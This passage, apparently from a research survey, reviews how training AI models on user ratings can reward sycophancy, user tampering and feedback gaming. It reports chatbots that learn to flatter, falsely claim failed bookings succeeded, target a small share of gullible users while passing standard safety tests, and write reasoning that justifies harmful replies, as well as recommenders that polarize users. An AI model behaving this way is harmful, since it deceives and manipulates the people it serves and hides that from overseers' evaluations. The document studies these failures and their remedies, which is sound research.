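The A/B test was poorly suited to catching the problem. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so it partly relied on the same signal OpenAI had just added to the reward. If people give a thumbs-up to flattery, a model that flatters them will do well in both training and testing.

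Late on Sunday, April 27, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

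OpenAI also promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let problems with a model's behavior block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even small updates. These changes affect the decision to release a model more directly than they affect the reward used to train it.

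How much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed is uncertain. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not report an experiment that separated their effect from that of the other changes. It also said that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

### Where sycophancy comes from

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) counts agreement as sycophantic only when the situation calls for correction or doubt. By this definition, a chatbot is sycophantic if it agrees with Nina that she can safely run through sharp pain, but not if it agrees that rest might help.

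The table covers three sets of human choices between chatbot replies. It shows how often people chose the more agreeable reply minus how often they chose the less agreeable one, in percentage points. In every set, the two replies were most often equally agreeable.

| Dataset | Who chose | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public site | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
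| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement is harmless, because people favor it when the user is right. The exception is Chatbot Arena, where users favored agreement most when someone made an invalid claim about morals or relationships. Their preference also grew with the stakes, from 7.8 points for low-stakes claims to 16.3 for high-stakes ones, whereas among the crowdworkers it fell from 12.5 to 2.9. The three sets contain different conversations and had different instructions, so who was choosing may not fully explain the gap. Still, the gap suggests that user votes can reward sycophancy where paid annotators' choices reward it much less.

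Preference data can't be the whole explanation, because models are often sycophantic before developers train on any. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three small open models after each stage of training. One test measured whether a model would drop a correct answer when the user objected, and others measured agreement with opinions and excessive validation in personal advice. After training on example replies but before preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

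These results are compatible with OpenAI's account. Yang and colleagues did not test a reward built from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in a live product, and an effect that is small on average could still be large when the data are skewed. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites work by Shapira and Benade, who found that preference training can increase or decrease sycophancy, depending on the bias in the comparisons.

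Replacing people with an AI judge doesn't solve the problem either. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. Some of the instructions were to reward validation, and those for social harmony were to favor avoiding corrections "even when the user is factually wrong." Small models trained to promote these values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of tests, compared with 36.9% for models trained to suppress them. The researchers had picked these 20 values as likely to increase inappropriate agreement, and 20 values picked at random had mixed effects.

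Memory had a larger effect. The same researchers gave 14 models a one-paragraph profile of an invented user, followed directly by a message from that user inviting unwarranted agreement. The profile raised the rate of inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, by an average of 7 percentage points and a range of 0.3 (Claude 4.6 Opus) to 21.4 (GPT-4o Mini). A profile of a different person made little difference, and a long conversation about science and mathematics slightly reduced the rate. When the researchers put such a conversation between the profile and the message, the increase over a model with no added context shrank to 2.4 points.

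Sycophancy has therefore persisted since 2025, but its rate varies by model. Without a profile, the 14 models agreed inappropriately in 0.2% to 48% of cases. On average, they did so 34% of the time when the user seemed closed to disagreement and 14% when the user seemed open to it. The profiles and messages were artificial, so these rates don't show how often models are sycophantic in ordinary use. Developers have also released newer models since.

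### What people rate highly

Training on users' ratings can reward sycophancy, because users may prefer sycophantic responses. In the experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants talked to an AI model about personal conflicts. Those given a sycophantic model rated its responses higher, trusted it more and were more likely to say they would use it again. They were also less willing to repair the conflict, perhaps partly because the model was less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

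*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) found a more limited effect. Naveed and Fain gave GPT-5.4-mini different instructions and randomly assigned each person to one version. In a separate test, a simulated user repeatedly pressed the model to accept a wrong answer. The version told to put accuracy first was right 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the model without special instructions and 9% for the most sycophantic version.

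About 200 people then discussed policy questions with one of the versions, and another 200 or so used a version to improve their emails. Participants found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the others. But they did not rate the sycophantic versions significantly above the ordinary model, and email quality did not differ significantly either. Each study had only about 50 people per version, so it could have missed smaller differences. The results suggest that training on ratings would discourage firm disagreement, even if it did not push the model towards ever more flattery.

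Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for a similar problem in real conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. They call an interaction disempowering if it leaves someone with less accurate beliefs, with value judgements that aren't really their own, or acting against their values. A transcript rarely shows what a person values, so they measured the potential for disempowerment instead. For example, the chatbot might confirm a user's theory that the government is watching them, declare a user's partner a narcissist, or write every message in a courtship for the user to send word for word.

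An AI model first filtered out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each kind of potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. This test is lenient, since a model that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe."

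Of 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, 0.076%, or about one in 1,300, had severe potential to distort beliefs. Severe potential of the other two kinds was rarer. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of any kind, compared with fewer than 1% of those about software.

Sharma and colleagues applied the same method to more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For all three kinds, conversations with moderate or severe potential got a larger share of thumbs-ups than the average conversation. The pattern held across subjects, so it isn't just that people who discuss relationships give more thumbs-ups. But the data can't show how the same users would have rated a more careful reply, and people who leave ratings may differ from those who don't.

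Conversations got fewer thumbs-ups than average, however, when there were signs that users had actually been harmed by acting against their values or adopting judgements that weren't their own. Some of these users had sent a message that Claude wrote and then regretted it, making comments such as "it wasn't me." But when users had come to believe something false, their ratings stayed above average, presumably because they didn't know it was false. Ratings can therefore reflect only the harms that users notice before they rate the conversation.

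The researchers also tested one of the preference models, or reward models, used to train Claude. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies and used the preference model to pick the best of up to 32 answers to each. Picking from more answers barely changed the share of disempowering replies. The preference model, which was trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers, therefore avoided the bias toward disempowering replies found in users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but did not reduce such replies much either.

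### What user feedback is good for

Learning from users could address some weaknesses of learning from annotators. Han and colleagues argue that annotators follow guidelines written by researchers, while users have their own goals and circumstances. An annotator who reads Nina's question about the race doesn't know how much it matters to her or whether she understood the answer. A chatbot trained only on annotators' judgements could be consistently tiresome in ways no annotator would notice.

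Complaints are especially useful. Even in its account of the GPT-4o failure, OpenAI said that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Users can often tell that a recipe lacks an ingredient or that a program won't run. But they can also give a thumbs-down to a justified refusal or an unwelcome truth, so someone still has to check what the complaint is about.

Written feedback makes it easier for a model to fix a poor reply. For *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) collected 1,000 cases in which a real user had objected to a chatbot's reply. They asked two models to improve each reply, with and without the user's comment. The larger model fixed the problem in 70% of cases without the comment and 89% with it. For the smaller model, the figures were 26% and 53%.

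Don-Yehiya and colleagues also looked at cases in which the larger model had fixed the problem only with the user's help. An AI judge that compared the revisions made with and without that help chose the corrected one just 34% of the time, which suggests that users notice faults an AI judge would miss. The evidence from real conversations is less certain than it looks, though, because another AI model decided whether each problem had been fixed, and it agreed with human checkers only slightly more often than chance. In a cleaner experiment, where the researchers planted the errors themselves, agreement was high and feedback still helped.

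Only some complaints should change the model for everyone. An AI model judged that only 47.9% of the real feedback would apply to all future users who asked the same question. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should have been vegan, the chatbot should remember that for this person rather than give everyone vegan recipes. If the user points out that the recipe never says when to add the pasta, the model should be trained on that correction. A single like or dislike doesn't show whether the feedback applies to everyone or only to that user.

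*Learning through Discernment* proposes trusting a user's verdict only when the user can check the result. Nina can tell whether the chatbot ignored her question or whether an exercise hurt, but she can't tell from a reassuring paragraph whether her cartilage is intact. Her heart reaction to that paragraph is therefore evidence about its tone, not its truth. For some products, later behavior can provide the missing evidence, as when a shopper politely thanks an assistant for bad advice but returns the item a week later.

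## Changing the user instead of serving the user

A system that learns from users' reactions can get more reward by finding out what people like or, if some tastes are easier to satisfy than others, by changing what they like. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) define "user tampering" as a recommender manipulating people's opinions through its suggestions as part of a policy to maximize long-term engagement.

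A ranker trained only to maximize the next click is not rewarded for later clicks that result from changing the user. The concern is mainly about recommenders trained by reinforcement learning to maximize reward over many steps, because they can choose items that get fewer clicks today but lead to more next month.

### From recommendation to preference to reward

Kasirzadeh and Evans illustrate the problem with two students who have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice clicked because politics interests her, and Bob because his friends appeared in the cover photos. The recommender has identical records for both, yet Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. A causal model of recommendation therefore needs a variable for preferences that the records don't show. Once the model includes it, a recommendation can lead to reward in two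 ways:

recommendation → click → reward

recommendation → preferences → later click → reward

Designers want the recommender to earn its reward through the shorter path. The longer path gives it an incentive to change the user whenever some preferences produce more clicks than others. Kasirzadeh and Evans define two conditions:

- User tampering is **learnable** if the recommender can affect the user's preferences and can raise its expected reward by doing so.
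- A recommender **exploits** user tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what it would have recommended after the same training in a world where recommendations could not affect preferences.

A system can change someone's tastes without meeting the definition of exploitation. A recommender that plays jazz to a jazz fan may deepen the fan's love of jazz, but it isn't tampering if it would have played the same music even without that effect.

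Researchers had already studied reward function tampering, in which a system alters the rule that converts outcomes into reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that user tampering is different because the recommender still gets the same reward for each click but makes the user more likely to click. They describe this as "transition tampering", meaning interference with how the environment moves from one state to the next, because the user is part of the system's environment.

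The distinction rules out several remedies for reward tampering. These remedies work only if the hidden quantity that the system might tamper with doesn't affect what the system observes next. In a recommender, that quantity is the user's preferences, which must affect clicks for the system to learn anything from the clicks.

One remedy that could still work is to model the user's preferences at the start, freeze the model, and reward the recommender for the engagement that the frozen model predicts. Changing the user then brings no extra reward. But if the user later becomes interested in politics on their own, the recommender will keep using the outdated model and rarely show them political content.

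### A simulated recommender that polarizes its users

To find out whether a learning algorithm would discover user tampering, Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a recommender that chooses between a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. It makes 30 recommendations to each user and earns one point per click. The five types of user start with these click probabilities:

| User | Left-wing item | Centrist item | Right-wing item |
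|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Moderate right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Strong right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

When a left-wing user receives a right-wing item, the probability that they will click on left-wing items rises by a random factor, up to a limit of 0.75. The reverse happens for right-wing users. The recommender isn't given this rule and learns by Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the long-run reward of each action in each situation.

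The trained recommender showed left-wing users centrist and left-wing items for most of the first quarter of the session, which revealed what kind of user it had. In the second quarter it mainly showed them right-wing items, even though they rarely clicked on them. It then showed mostly left-wing items to users who had become more left-wing. It did the reverse with right-wing users and showed centrist items to centrists, since the simulation offered no way to polarize them. It also used this strategy on types of user that were absent from training.

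A recommender can gain clicks over time by showing a strong-left user a right-wing item. The user clicks on that item with probability 0.1, compared with 0.4 for a left-wing item, so showing it loses 0.3 expected clicks. Suppose it also raises the user's later probability of clicking on left-wing items from 0.40 to 0.44. Each later left-wing item then brings 0.04 more expected clicks, and the recommender makes up the loss after 0.3 ÷ 0.04 = 7.5 further steps.

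If every right-wing item multiplies the probability by 1.1 in this way, the best plan is to show seven of them and then 23 left-wing items. That earns about 18 clicks, compared with 12 from showing only left-wing items. With only five steps left, showing a right-wing item would lose clicks.

Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarizing effect into their simulated users. They based it loosely on research which found that exposure to opposing views can increase polarization, but did not try to reproduce the size of the effect in real people. The simulation shows that a standard algorithm can find and use such an effect if it exists, but not how often real recommenders do so.

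A much cruder policy, which recommended at random for ten steps and then recommended only the source with the most clicks per showing, did about as well. It may have polarized some users by chance during the random phase. Kasirzadeh and Evans find it worrying that the algorithm kept learning to tamper even though a policy not designed to tamper could get similar rewards. But the result also suggests that a company might lose little engagement by preventing deliberate tampering.

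### Whose preferences should count

People often come to like things they once disliked, and many are glad of the change. Preventing every change in preferences would therefore prevent some good ones. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) provides a mathematical framework for deciding which changes a system should pursue.

Reinforcement learning usually models the world as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving between states, and one reward function. A Dynamic Reward MDP replaces the single reward function with a family of them, R_θ, where θ is the person's cognitive state, which includes anything that affects how they judge an outcome, such as tastes, beliefs and mood. The system's actions can change θ, so the same person can score the same action differently at different times.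 The "best" policy therefore depends on which cognitive state is used to score it.

Suppose a music app can play a listener, Omar, either his usual songs or opera each evening. At first he scores his usual songs 1 and opera −2. One evening of opera permanently changes his tastes, and he then scores opera 4 and his usual songs 0. Without the app, he would keep his old tastes and play his usual songs. Carroll and colleagues compare eight targets, and the table applies each one to ten evenings of music.

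| Target | Whose scores count | Usual songs | Opera | The app plays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Omar's on each evening | 10 | 34 | Opera |
| Final reward | Omar's at the end | 10 | 40 | Opera |
| Initial reward | Omar's at the start | 10 | −20 | Usual songs |
| Natural-shifts reward | Omar's as he would have become without the app | 10 | −20 | Usual songs |
| Constrained real-time reward | Omar's on each evening, but the app may not change his tastes | 10 | Not allowed | Usual songs |
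| Myopic reward | Omar's tonight, ignoring later evenings | 1 | −2 | Usual songs |
| Privileged reward | Those of whichever Omar the designer chooses | 10 or 0 | −20 or 40 | Depends on the choice |
| Unambiguous desirability | Both Omars must find the result at least as good as having no app | 10 and 0 | −20 and 40 | Usual songs |

Suppose Nina's chatbot can give her plain answers or flattering ones. At first she scores plain answers 1 and flattery −2. After some flattery she comes to need it, and she then scores flattery 4 and plain answers 0. Omar's scores are the same, so every target treats the two cases alike. Any target that lets Omar discover opera also lets the chatbot make Nina dependent on flattery. Yet most people would welcome the change in Omar and object to the change in Nina.

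Carroll and colleagues compare a recommender that turns someone into a conspiracy theorist with an AI trainer that nudges a tired person to exercise. The two cases are mathematically identical, but people are likely to judge them differently. The difference must come from something the scores don't measure, such as whether the system deceived the person or whether the new taste makes the rest of their life worse.

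Carroll and colleagues suggest that a richer model could let people score changes in their own preferences. Omar might say in advance that he would like to learn to enjoy opera, and Nina that she never wants to depend on praise. This would help with changes that people can foresee. Asking them afterwards is less reliable, because if Nina has come to depend on praise, she may say that she is happy with the chatbot that gives it.

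But relying on a person's original preferences can lock in views they would otherwise have outgrown, and it can still change their preferences. In another example from the paper, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition turns him into a poet who dislikes being one, then keeps him writing poetry because the original Derek would have approved.

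Current training methods don't avoid the problem. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning resemble the real-time target, since each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment. RLHF resembles the final target, because raters judge a reply after reading it. If the reply misled or charmed them, their judgement reflects that.

Each of the eight targets either permits some unwelcome influence or is so cautious that the system can do very little. Developers still have to decide which changes to users are legitimate, whatever formula they choose.

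### Chatbots trained on simulated thumbs

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) tests what a chatbot learns when its reward comes from users who can be led to rate bad replies highly. The paper calls this feedback "gameable" and uses "feedback gaming" to mean getting good ratings by harmful means such as deception.

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training. In each round, the model talked to users simulated by other language models. The researchers labelled the best-rated conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated as thumbs-down, trained the model on them, and repeated the process with the new version. The experiments used 128,000 different opening situations in four settings.

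| Setting | Turns | What the user wants | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | 1 | Support for a harmful habit or plan | To encourage it |
| Booking | 2 | A ticket, but the booking tool fails | To claim success, ignore the failure or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on an action | 2 | Help deciding whether to try something harmful | To leave out the risks and nudge the user towards it |
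| Political questions | 1 | An answer to a loaded question | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Harmful behavior emerged within a few rounds. The original model had almost always behaved properly in every setting except advice, where it sometimes gave harmful answers. Similar training also made Gemma 2 models more harmful, including one with 27 billion parameters.

Williams and colleagues first simulated only users whose feedback could be gamed. This was least realistic for therapy-style talk, so there they then made only some users gameable. The backgrounds of these users suggested that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, while the other users seemed independent. Even when just 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognize them and encourage their harmful plans while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It could do this even when the backgrounds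 did not say that the users were gullible.

Such a small group can shape what the model learns because a policy chooses a reply for each situation separately. Suppose that careful advice gets a thumbs-up from 60% of independent users and 20% of gullible ones, while encouragement gets one from 10% of independent users and 90% of gullible ones. If 2% of users are gullible, giving everyone careful advice gets a thumbs-up in 59.2% of conversations, and giving everyone encouragement gets one in 11.6%. Encouraging only the gullible users and giving the rest careful advice gets the highest rate, 60.6%. In an A/B test, the chatbot that targets vulnerable people would therefore look slightly better than the one that gives everyone careful advice.

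Standard tests mostly did not detect the change. Williams and colleagues ran public tests of sycophancy and toxicity on the trained models, and the scores were often no worse than before training. The model that targeted 2% of users scored no differently from the original. General tests contain few of the cues that trigger the harmful replies, so a model can pass them and still harm the users it has learned to recognize.

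The researchers then tried to prevent the harm by mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data, but this did little, even when the examples made up 75% of the data. The added examples did improve scores on some of the tests, which could make a harmful model look safe.

Another approach used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often reduced the harm, but no version tested worked best in every setting. In therapy-style talk and political questions, the model could still learn harmful behavior from borderline conversations that the filter let through. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model instead learned to steer users away from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This is harder for a filter to catch because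 the same question could be good advice.

When the researchers had a trained model write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified harmful replies as good for the user. Training had never rewarded the reasoning itself. A developer who read and trusted these explanations might conclude that the model meant well.

### How feedback gaming differs from tampering

Feedback gaming can succeed without changing anyone's preferences. If a chatbot lies to a user about booking a ticket, the user gives a thumbs-up because they believe they have it, but their desire for a ticket hasn't changed. The test for tampering helps identify such cases, because a strategy that would work just as well even if the system couldn't change the user's later preferences is gaming without tampering.

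By this test, a chatbot that flatters someone who already enjoys flattery is gaming. It is tampering if it gives up good ratings today to make someone need flattery later. The advice setting is closer to tampering, because the chatbot nudges the simulated user to do something enjoyable, and that enjoyment improves later ratings. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this setting is unrealistic.

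The distinction affects which remedies can work. Most remedies for recommenders are meant to remove the incentive to change people over time, but a chatbot can get an undeserved rating without changing the person.

### Shortening the horizon

The simplest remedy for tampering is to reward the system only for the user's immediate reaction. In the political simulation, a recommender rewarded only for the next click would show a strong-left user a left-wing item every time, because it would gain nothing by giving up a click.

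*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies systems that change the data they later receive, including recommenders that change their users' interests or drive some users away. The paper tests learners in a game where one action adds half a point in the current round but subtracts a full point in the next. A learner that counts only the current round should always choose that action, and ordinary learners did.

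The result changed when the researchers trained many learners side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Learners that happened to give up the half-point scored better over time, so their copies spread. Each learner was still training for immediate reward, but selection favored those that acted as if they were planning ahead. Even without selection, one common algorithm gave up the half-point 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs.

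A company can recreate this arrangement by accident. It may train a ranker or a chatbot on immediate reactions, then compare versions in A/B tests and keep whichever brings the most people back. The A/B tests select for long-term effects that the training ignored.

Krueger and colleagues proposed moving learners between separate copies of the environment, so that no learner would benefit from changes it had made. The method worked in their simple tests but not in a simulated news recommender.

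A short horizon can also make some harms worse. Clickbait gets a click today but reduces trust in the site later, and a system that ignores later effects can't learn to avoid clickbait. Carroll and colleagues (2024) therefore conclude that neither shortening nor lengthening the horizon reliably removes harmful influence.

Shortening the horizon protects users even less when the system generates content. Williams and colleagues found harmful behavior in conversations of one or two turns, which can hardly be made shorter. A recommender usually has to change someone through a series of existing items, whereas a chatbot can win their approval with a single tailored reply. When the researchers trained on conversations of up to ten steps, they saw no significant increase in harm. They attribute this to unstable training, so the result does not show that longer horizons are safe.

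### Penalizing changes in preferences

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose predicting how a recommender would change its users before releasing it. They train a model on records of what users saw and chose, then use it to simulate how preferences would develop under a new recommender. For comparison, they simulate a recommender that picks items at random and treat the resulting changes as a rough guide to how preferences would develop without steering.

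The recommender's reward adds three scores for the items users choose: one based on their current preferences, one on their starting preferences, and one on the preferences they would have developed if shown random items. A recommender that greatly changed users' preferences would score well on the first but badly on the other two.

The table gives the results for simulated users when the researchers trained and scored the recommenders with full knowledge of how preferences change.

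| Recommender | Current preferences | Starting preferences | Preferences under random items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long horizon with the penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The penalty largely removed the unwanted shift but reduced engagement by about 30%. It also worked when the researchers had to estimate users' preferences from their choices. As in the political simulation, the researchers had chosen conditions that would reward manipulation, and they warn that real people are more complex.

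This penalty is difficult to apply to a chatbot because there is no obvious baseline. Randomly chosen videos can serve as a baseline for a recommender because people made each one to be watched, but randomly chosen words are gibberish. A developer could compare Nina with how she would have changed using an earlier version of the chatbot, but that version may already be sycophantic. Comparing her with someone who has no chatbot would also penalize useful changes, such as learning to train without injuring her knee.

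The penalty would also miss many cases of feedback gaming. If a chatbot falsely claims that a booking succeeded, the user's preferences don't change, so the penalty would be zero.

### Ignoring rewards that pass through preferences

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) try to remove an AI system's incentive to change people without penalizing change itself. They call a part of the world, such as a person's political beliefs, "delicate" if it is hard to say what it should be like and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it. The system earns reward for the effects of its actions except those that pass through the delicate part.

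In Farquhar and colleagues' simplest example, a robot has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 point and the short route earns 10, but a person is standing on the short route, and the robot could push them into a river. Their method treats the person's position as delicate and calculates the robot's reward as if the person had stayed on the path. The robot therefore gains nothing by pushing them and takes the long route. If the person falls in by accident, the robot can still take the short route.

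For a recommender, the equivalent is to calculate reward as if the user's preferences had developed under some trusted policy, or had not changed at all. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in Krueger and colleagues' simulated news recommender. Preferences drifted more slowly, and the recommendations stayed about as accurate.

Some drift remained because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw, so even random recommendations changed them. Removing the incentive to change people is therefore enough only if the side effects of ordinary recommendations are harmless, which Farquhar and colleagues say is hard to prove. Beyond a single step, developers also can't use experiments alone to measure how much of an effect passed through the user's preferences, so they have to rely on assumptions or a simulation.

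Ordinary RLHF already partly resembles this method, because the reward model stays fixed while the chatbot trains against it, so changing real users brings no extra reward during that round. But if the developer refits the reward model to the reactions of users whom the chatbot has already influenced, as happens when a company trains each version on conversations with the previous one, changing users' preferences can again increase reward. A developer could prevent this by scoring replies with a model of users' earlier preferences, but the chatbot would then serve people who have changed for good reasons less well.

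Feedback gaming is harder to remove this way because it often works by changing the user's beliefs, which an assistant that answers questions is supposed to do. The false booking message earns a thumbs-up by making the user believe they have a ticket, and so does a true one. If the developer ignored all reward earned by changing the user's beliefs, the chatbot would get no reward for telling the truth either.

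The developer has to reward the chatbot for something other than the user's impression. In the booking setting, this could be a record from the airline that the ticket exists. When there is no such record, people other than the user can judge the reply. Williams and colleagues point out that a chatbot usually knows nothing about the annotator who will rate it, so it can't tailor a trick to that person. It can still learn tricks that work on most annotators. They cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which RLHF taught models to convince human annotators that wrong answers were right.

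### Evidence from real people

The main experiments on tampering and targeting used simulated users, so their results depend on how researchers expected people to react. Williams and colleagues argue that the findings matter as long as a small minority of real users would reward harmful replies. Testing this on real people would mean repeatedly exposing vulnerable users to a chatbot that was learning to exploit them, which would be expensive and hard to justify ethically.

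Deployed products have shown milder forms of feedback gaming. GPT-4o flattered users after its April 2025 update, and Han and colleagues found that a chatbot said goodbye at the wrong times after training on heart reactions. Neither case shows that a chatbot singled out vulnerable people or changed anyone's lasting preferences.

In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2025), 1,000 participants talked to AI assistants with assigned opinions and personalities. People consistently preferred assistants that shared their opinions, and found them more trustworthy, competent, warm and persuasive. Matching people's personalities had little or no such benefit. The experiment did not train a model on these ratings, but it makes the simulated political setting more plausible, because a chatbot that learned to guess and repeat users' opinions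 could get better ratings.

Preferences also change without any AI system steering them. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) reports that participants' answers to moral questions shifted over time, and that AI models predicted answers less accurately for people whose preferences were unstable. So a change in what Nina asks for is weak evidence that her chatbot caused it. A developer who froze a model of her preferences would also freeze some answers that she might have changed a week later.

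Some newer papers argue that developers should manage these changes instead of trying to satisfy fixed preferences. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes measuring and governing how AI systems influence the formation of preferences. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the question from one user to a population whose norms change. Both proposals still need a way to decide which changes are acceptable, the difficulty that Omar and Nina illustrate.

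Persuasion experiments, such as those in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), examine how models manipulate people, but not whether training on feedback makes them do it. A Google DeepMind study, *Tailored to you* (2026), comes closer to showing how people change through repeated use. In it, 992 people asked language models for advice every day for five days. Some used an ordinary model, and others used one personalized with either their earlier conversations or their survey answers. Several changes in how people interacted with the models came mainly from repeated use rather than personalization.

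A study of tampering that only compared users before and after a week with a chatbot could mistake the effects of familiarity for manipulation. To tell them apart, it would need to compare two chatbots that people used equally often, only one of which was trained on users' later reactions.

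## Measuring influence without a common feed

Comparing two chatbots on real people takes time, and some of those people get the worse version. Companies that run recommenders can often delay this kind of test by first using records of what an earlier version showed and how people reacted. Outside researchers can measure a feed's influence by comparing it with a simpler feed of posts from the same platform. Both approaches are much harder when the system writes its own replies.

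### Estimating a new policy from old records

Suppose an exercise app has recorded 1,000 recommendations. It showed a stretching video 800 times, which brought 80 clicks, and a strength video 200 times, which brought 30. A new ranker would show the strength video 80% of the time and the stretching video 20%. Off-policy evaluation estimates the new ranker's click rate from the old records:

estimate = (1/n) × Σ rᵢ × π(yᵢ | xᵢ) / π₀(yᵢ | xᵢ)

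Here n is the number of records, rᵢ is the reward in record i, π is the new policy, and π₀ is the policy that produced the records. The ratio of the two probabilities is the importance weight. A click on the stretching video gets a weight of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, and a click on the strength video gets 0.8/0.2, or 4. The estimate, which doesn't require anyone to use the new ranker, is therefore (80 × 0.25 + 30 × 4)/1,000, or 14%, compared with 11% under the old ranker.

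The formula works only if the old policy had some chance of showing everything the new one might show. If the app had never shown the strength video, there would be no clicks on it to reweight, and the formula would treat it as a video that nobody clicks on.

Platforms can meet this condition by sometimes choosing at random. If the old policy gave each of ten items an equal chance, no weight can exceed 10, because the new probability is at most 1 and the old one is 0.1. Even if the new policy always shows the same item, about a tenth of the old policy's records involve that item.

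Text is much harder because the probabilities of its tokens multiply. Suppose an old chatbot gives each token of a 100-token reply a probability of 0.9, and a new chatbot gives each one 0.99. Each token is only 10% more likely under the new chatbot, but the weight for the whole reply is 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800. The old chatbot writes this reply about once in 38,000 conversations, while the new one writes it 37% of the time.

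A log of 10,000 conversations will probably not contain the reply, in which case the estimate leaves out more than a third of what the new chatbot would do. If the reply appears once and gets a thumbs-up, that reaction adds 1.38 to the estimated share of replies with a thumbs-up, even though a share can't exceed 1.

The damage depends on how much the two models differ. Suppose each token is a choice between two words, to which the old model assigns equal probability. Dividing the number of records by the average squared weight gives roughly the number of direct observations they are equivalent to.

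| New model's probability for the word it favors | Old records needed to equal one direct observation of a 100-token reply |
|---|---|
| 0.55 | 2.7 |
| 0.60 | 50 |
| 0.70 | 2.8 million |
| 0.90 | 3 × 10²¹ |

Importance weighting can work for a very small update to a chatbot, but it does not work once the model's choice of words has changed substantially, even if its answers mean mostly the same thing.

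### Making the weights smaller

One solution is to evaluate the choice of prompt instead of the choice of words. In *Prompt Optimization with Logged Bandit Data*, Kiyohara, Cao and colleagues (2025) consider a system that picks one of several prompts for each user and passes it to a fixed language model. A film service, for example, might ask for a description that stresses either the romance or the car chases. If the system chose evenly among ten prompts in the past, the weights again can't exceed 10. But the records can then be used only to evaluate new ways of choosing among those prompts, not a new language model.

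With thousands of prompts, the weights grow large again. Kiyohara and colleagues therefore pool similar sentences. They estimate how likely each policy is to produce something close to the recorded sentence, and use the ratio of the two probabilities as the weight. A click on "a tense chase through Paris" then also counts as evidence about "a gripping pursuit across Paris". The old policy only needs to have been able to produce a similar sentence, not the same one. They designed the method to find better prompt policies, and report a fivefold increase in performance in a test where a language model wrote personalized film descriptions.

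Wider pooling makes the estimate steadier but less accurate, because it treats different sentences as equivalent. This may be harmless for film descriptions, but in medical advice, "you can run on Sunday" and "you can't run on Sunday" have nearly the same wording and opposite consequences.

Another fix is to have the new model write replies and score them with a reward model. This needs no weights, but the estimate depends on the reward model's accuracy. Han and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between predicted and actual heart reactions, but Meta had not yet trained the chatbots they studied to earn hearts. If a company has trained the new chatbot against the same reward model, the estimate will also include any errors the chatbot has learned to exploit.

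Bhargava, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback*, combine the two approaches in what statisticians call a doubly robust estimate:

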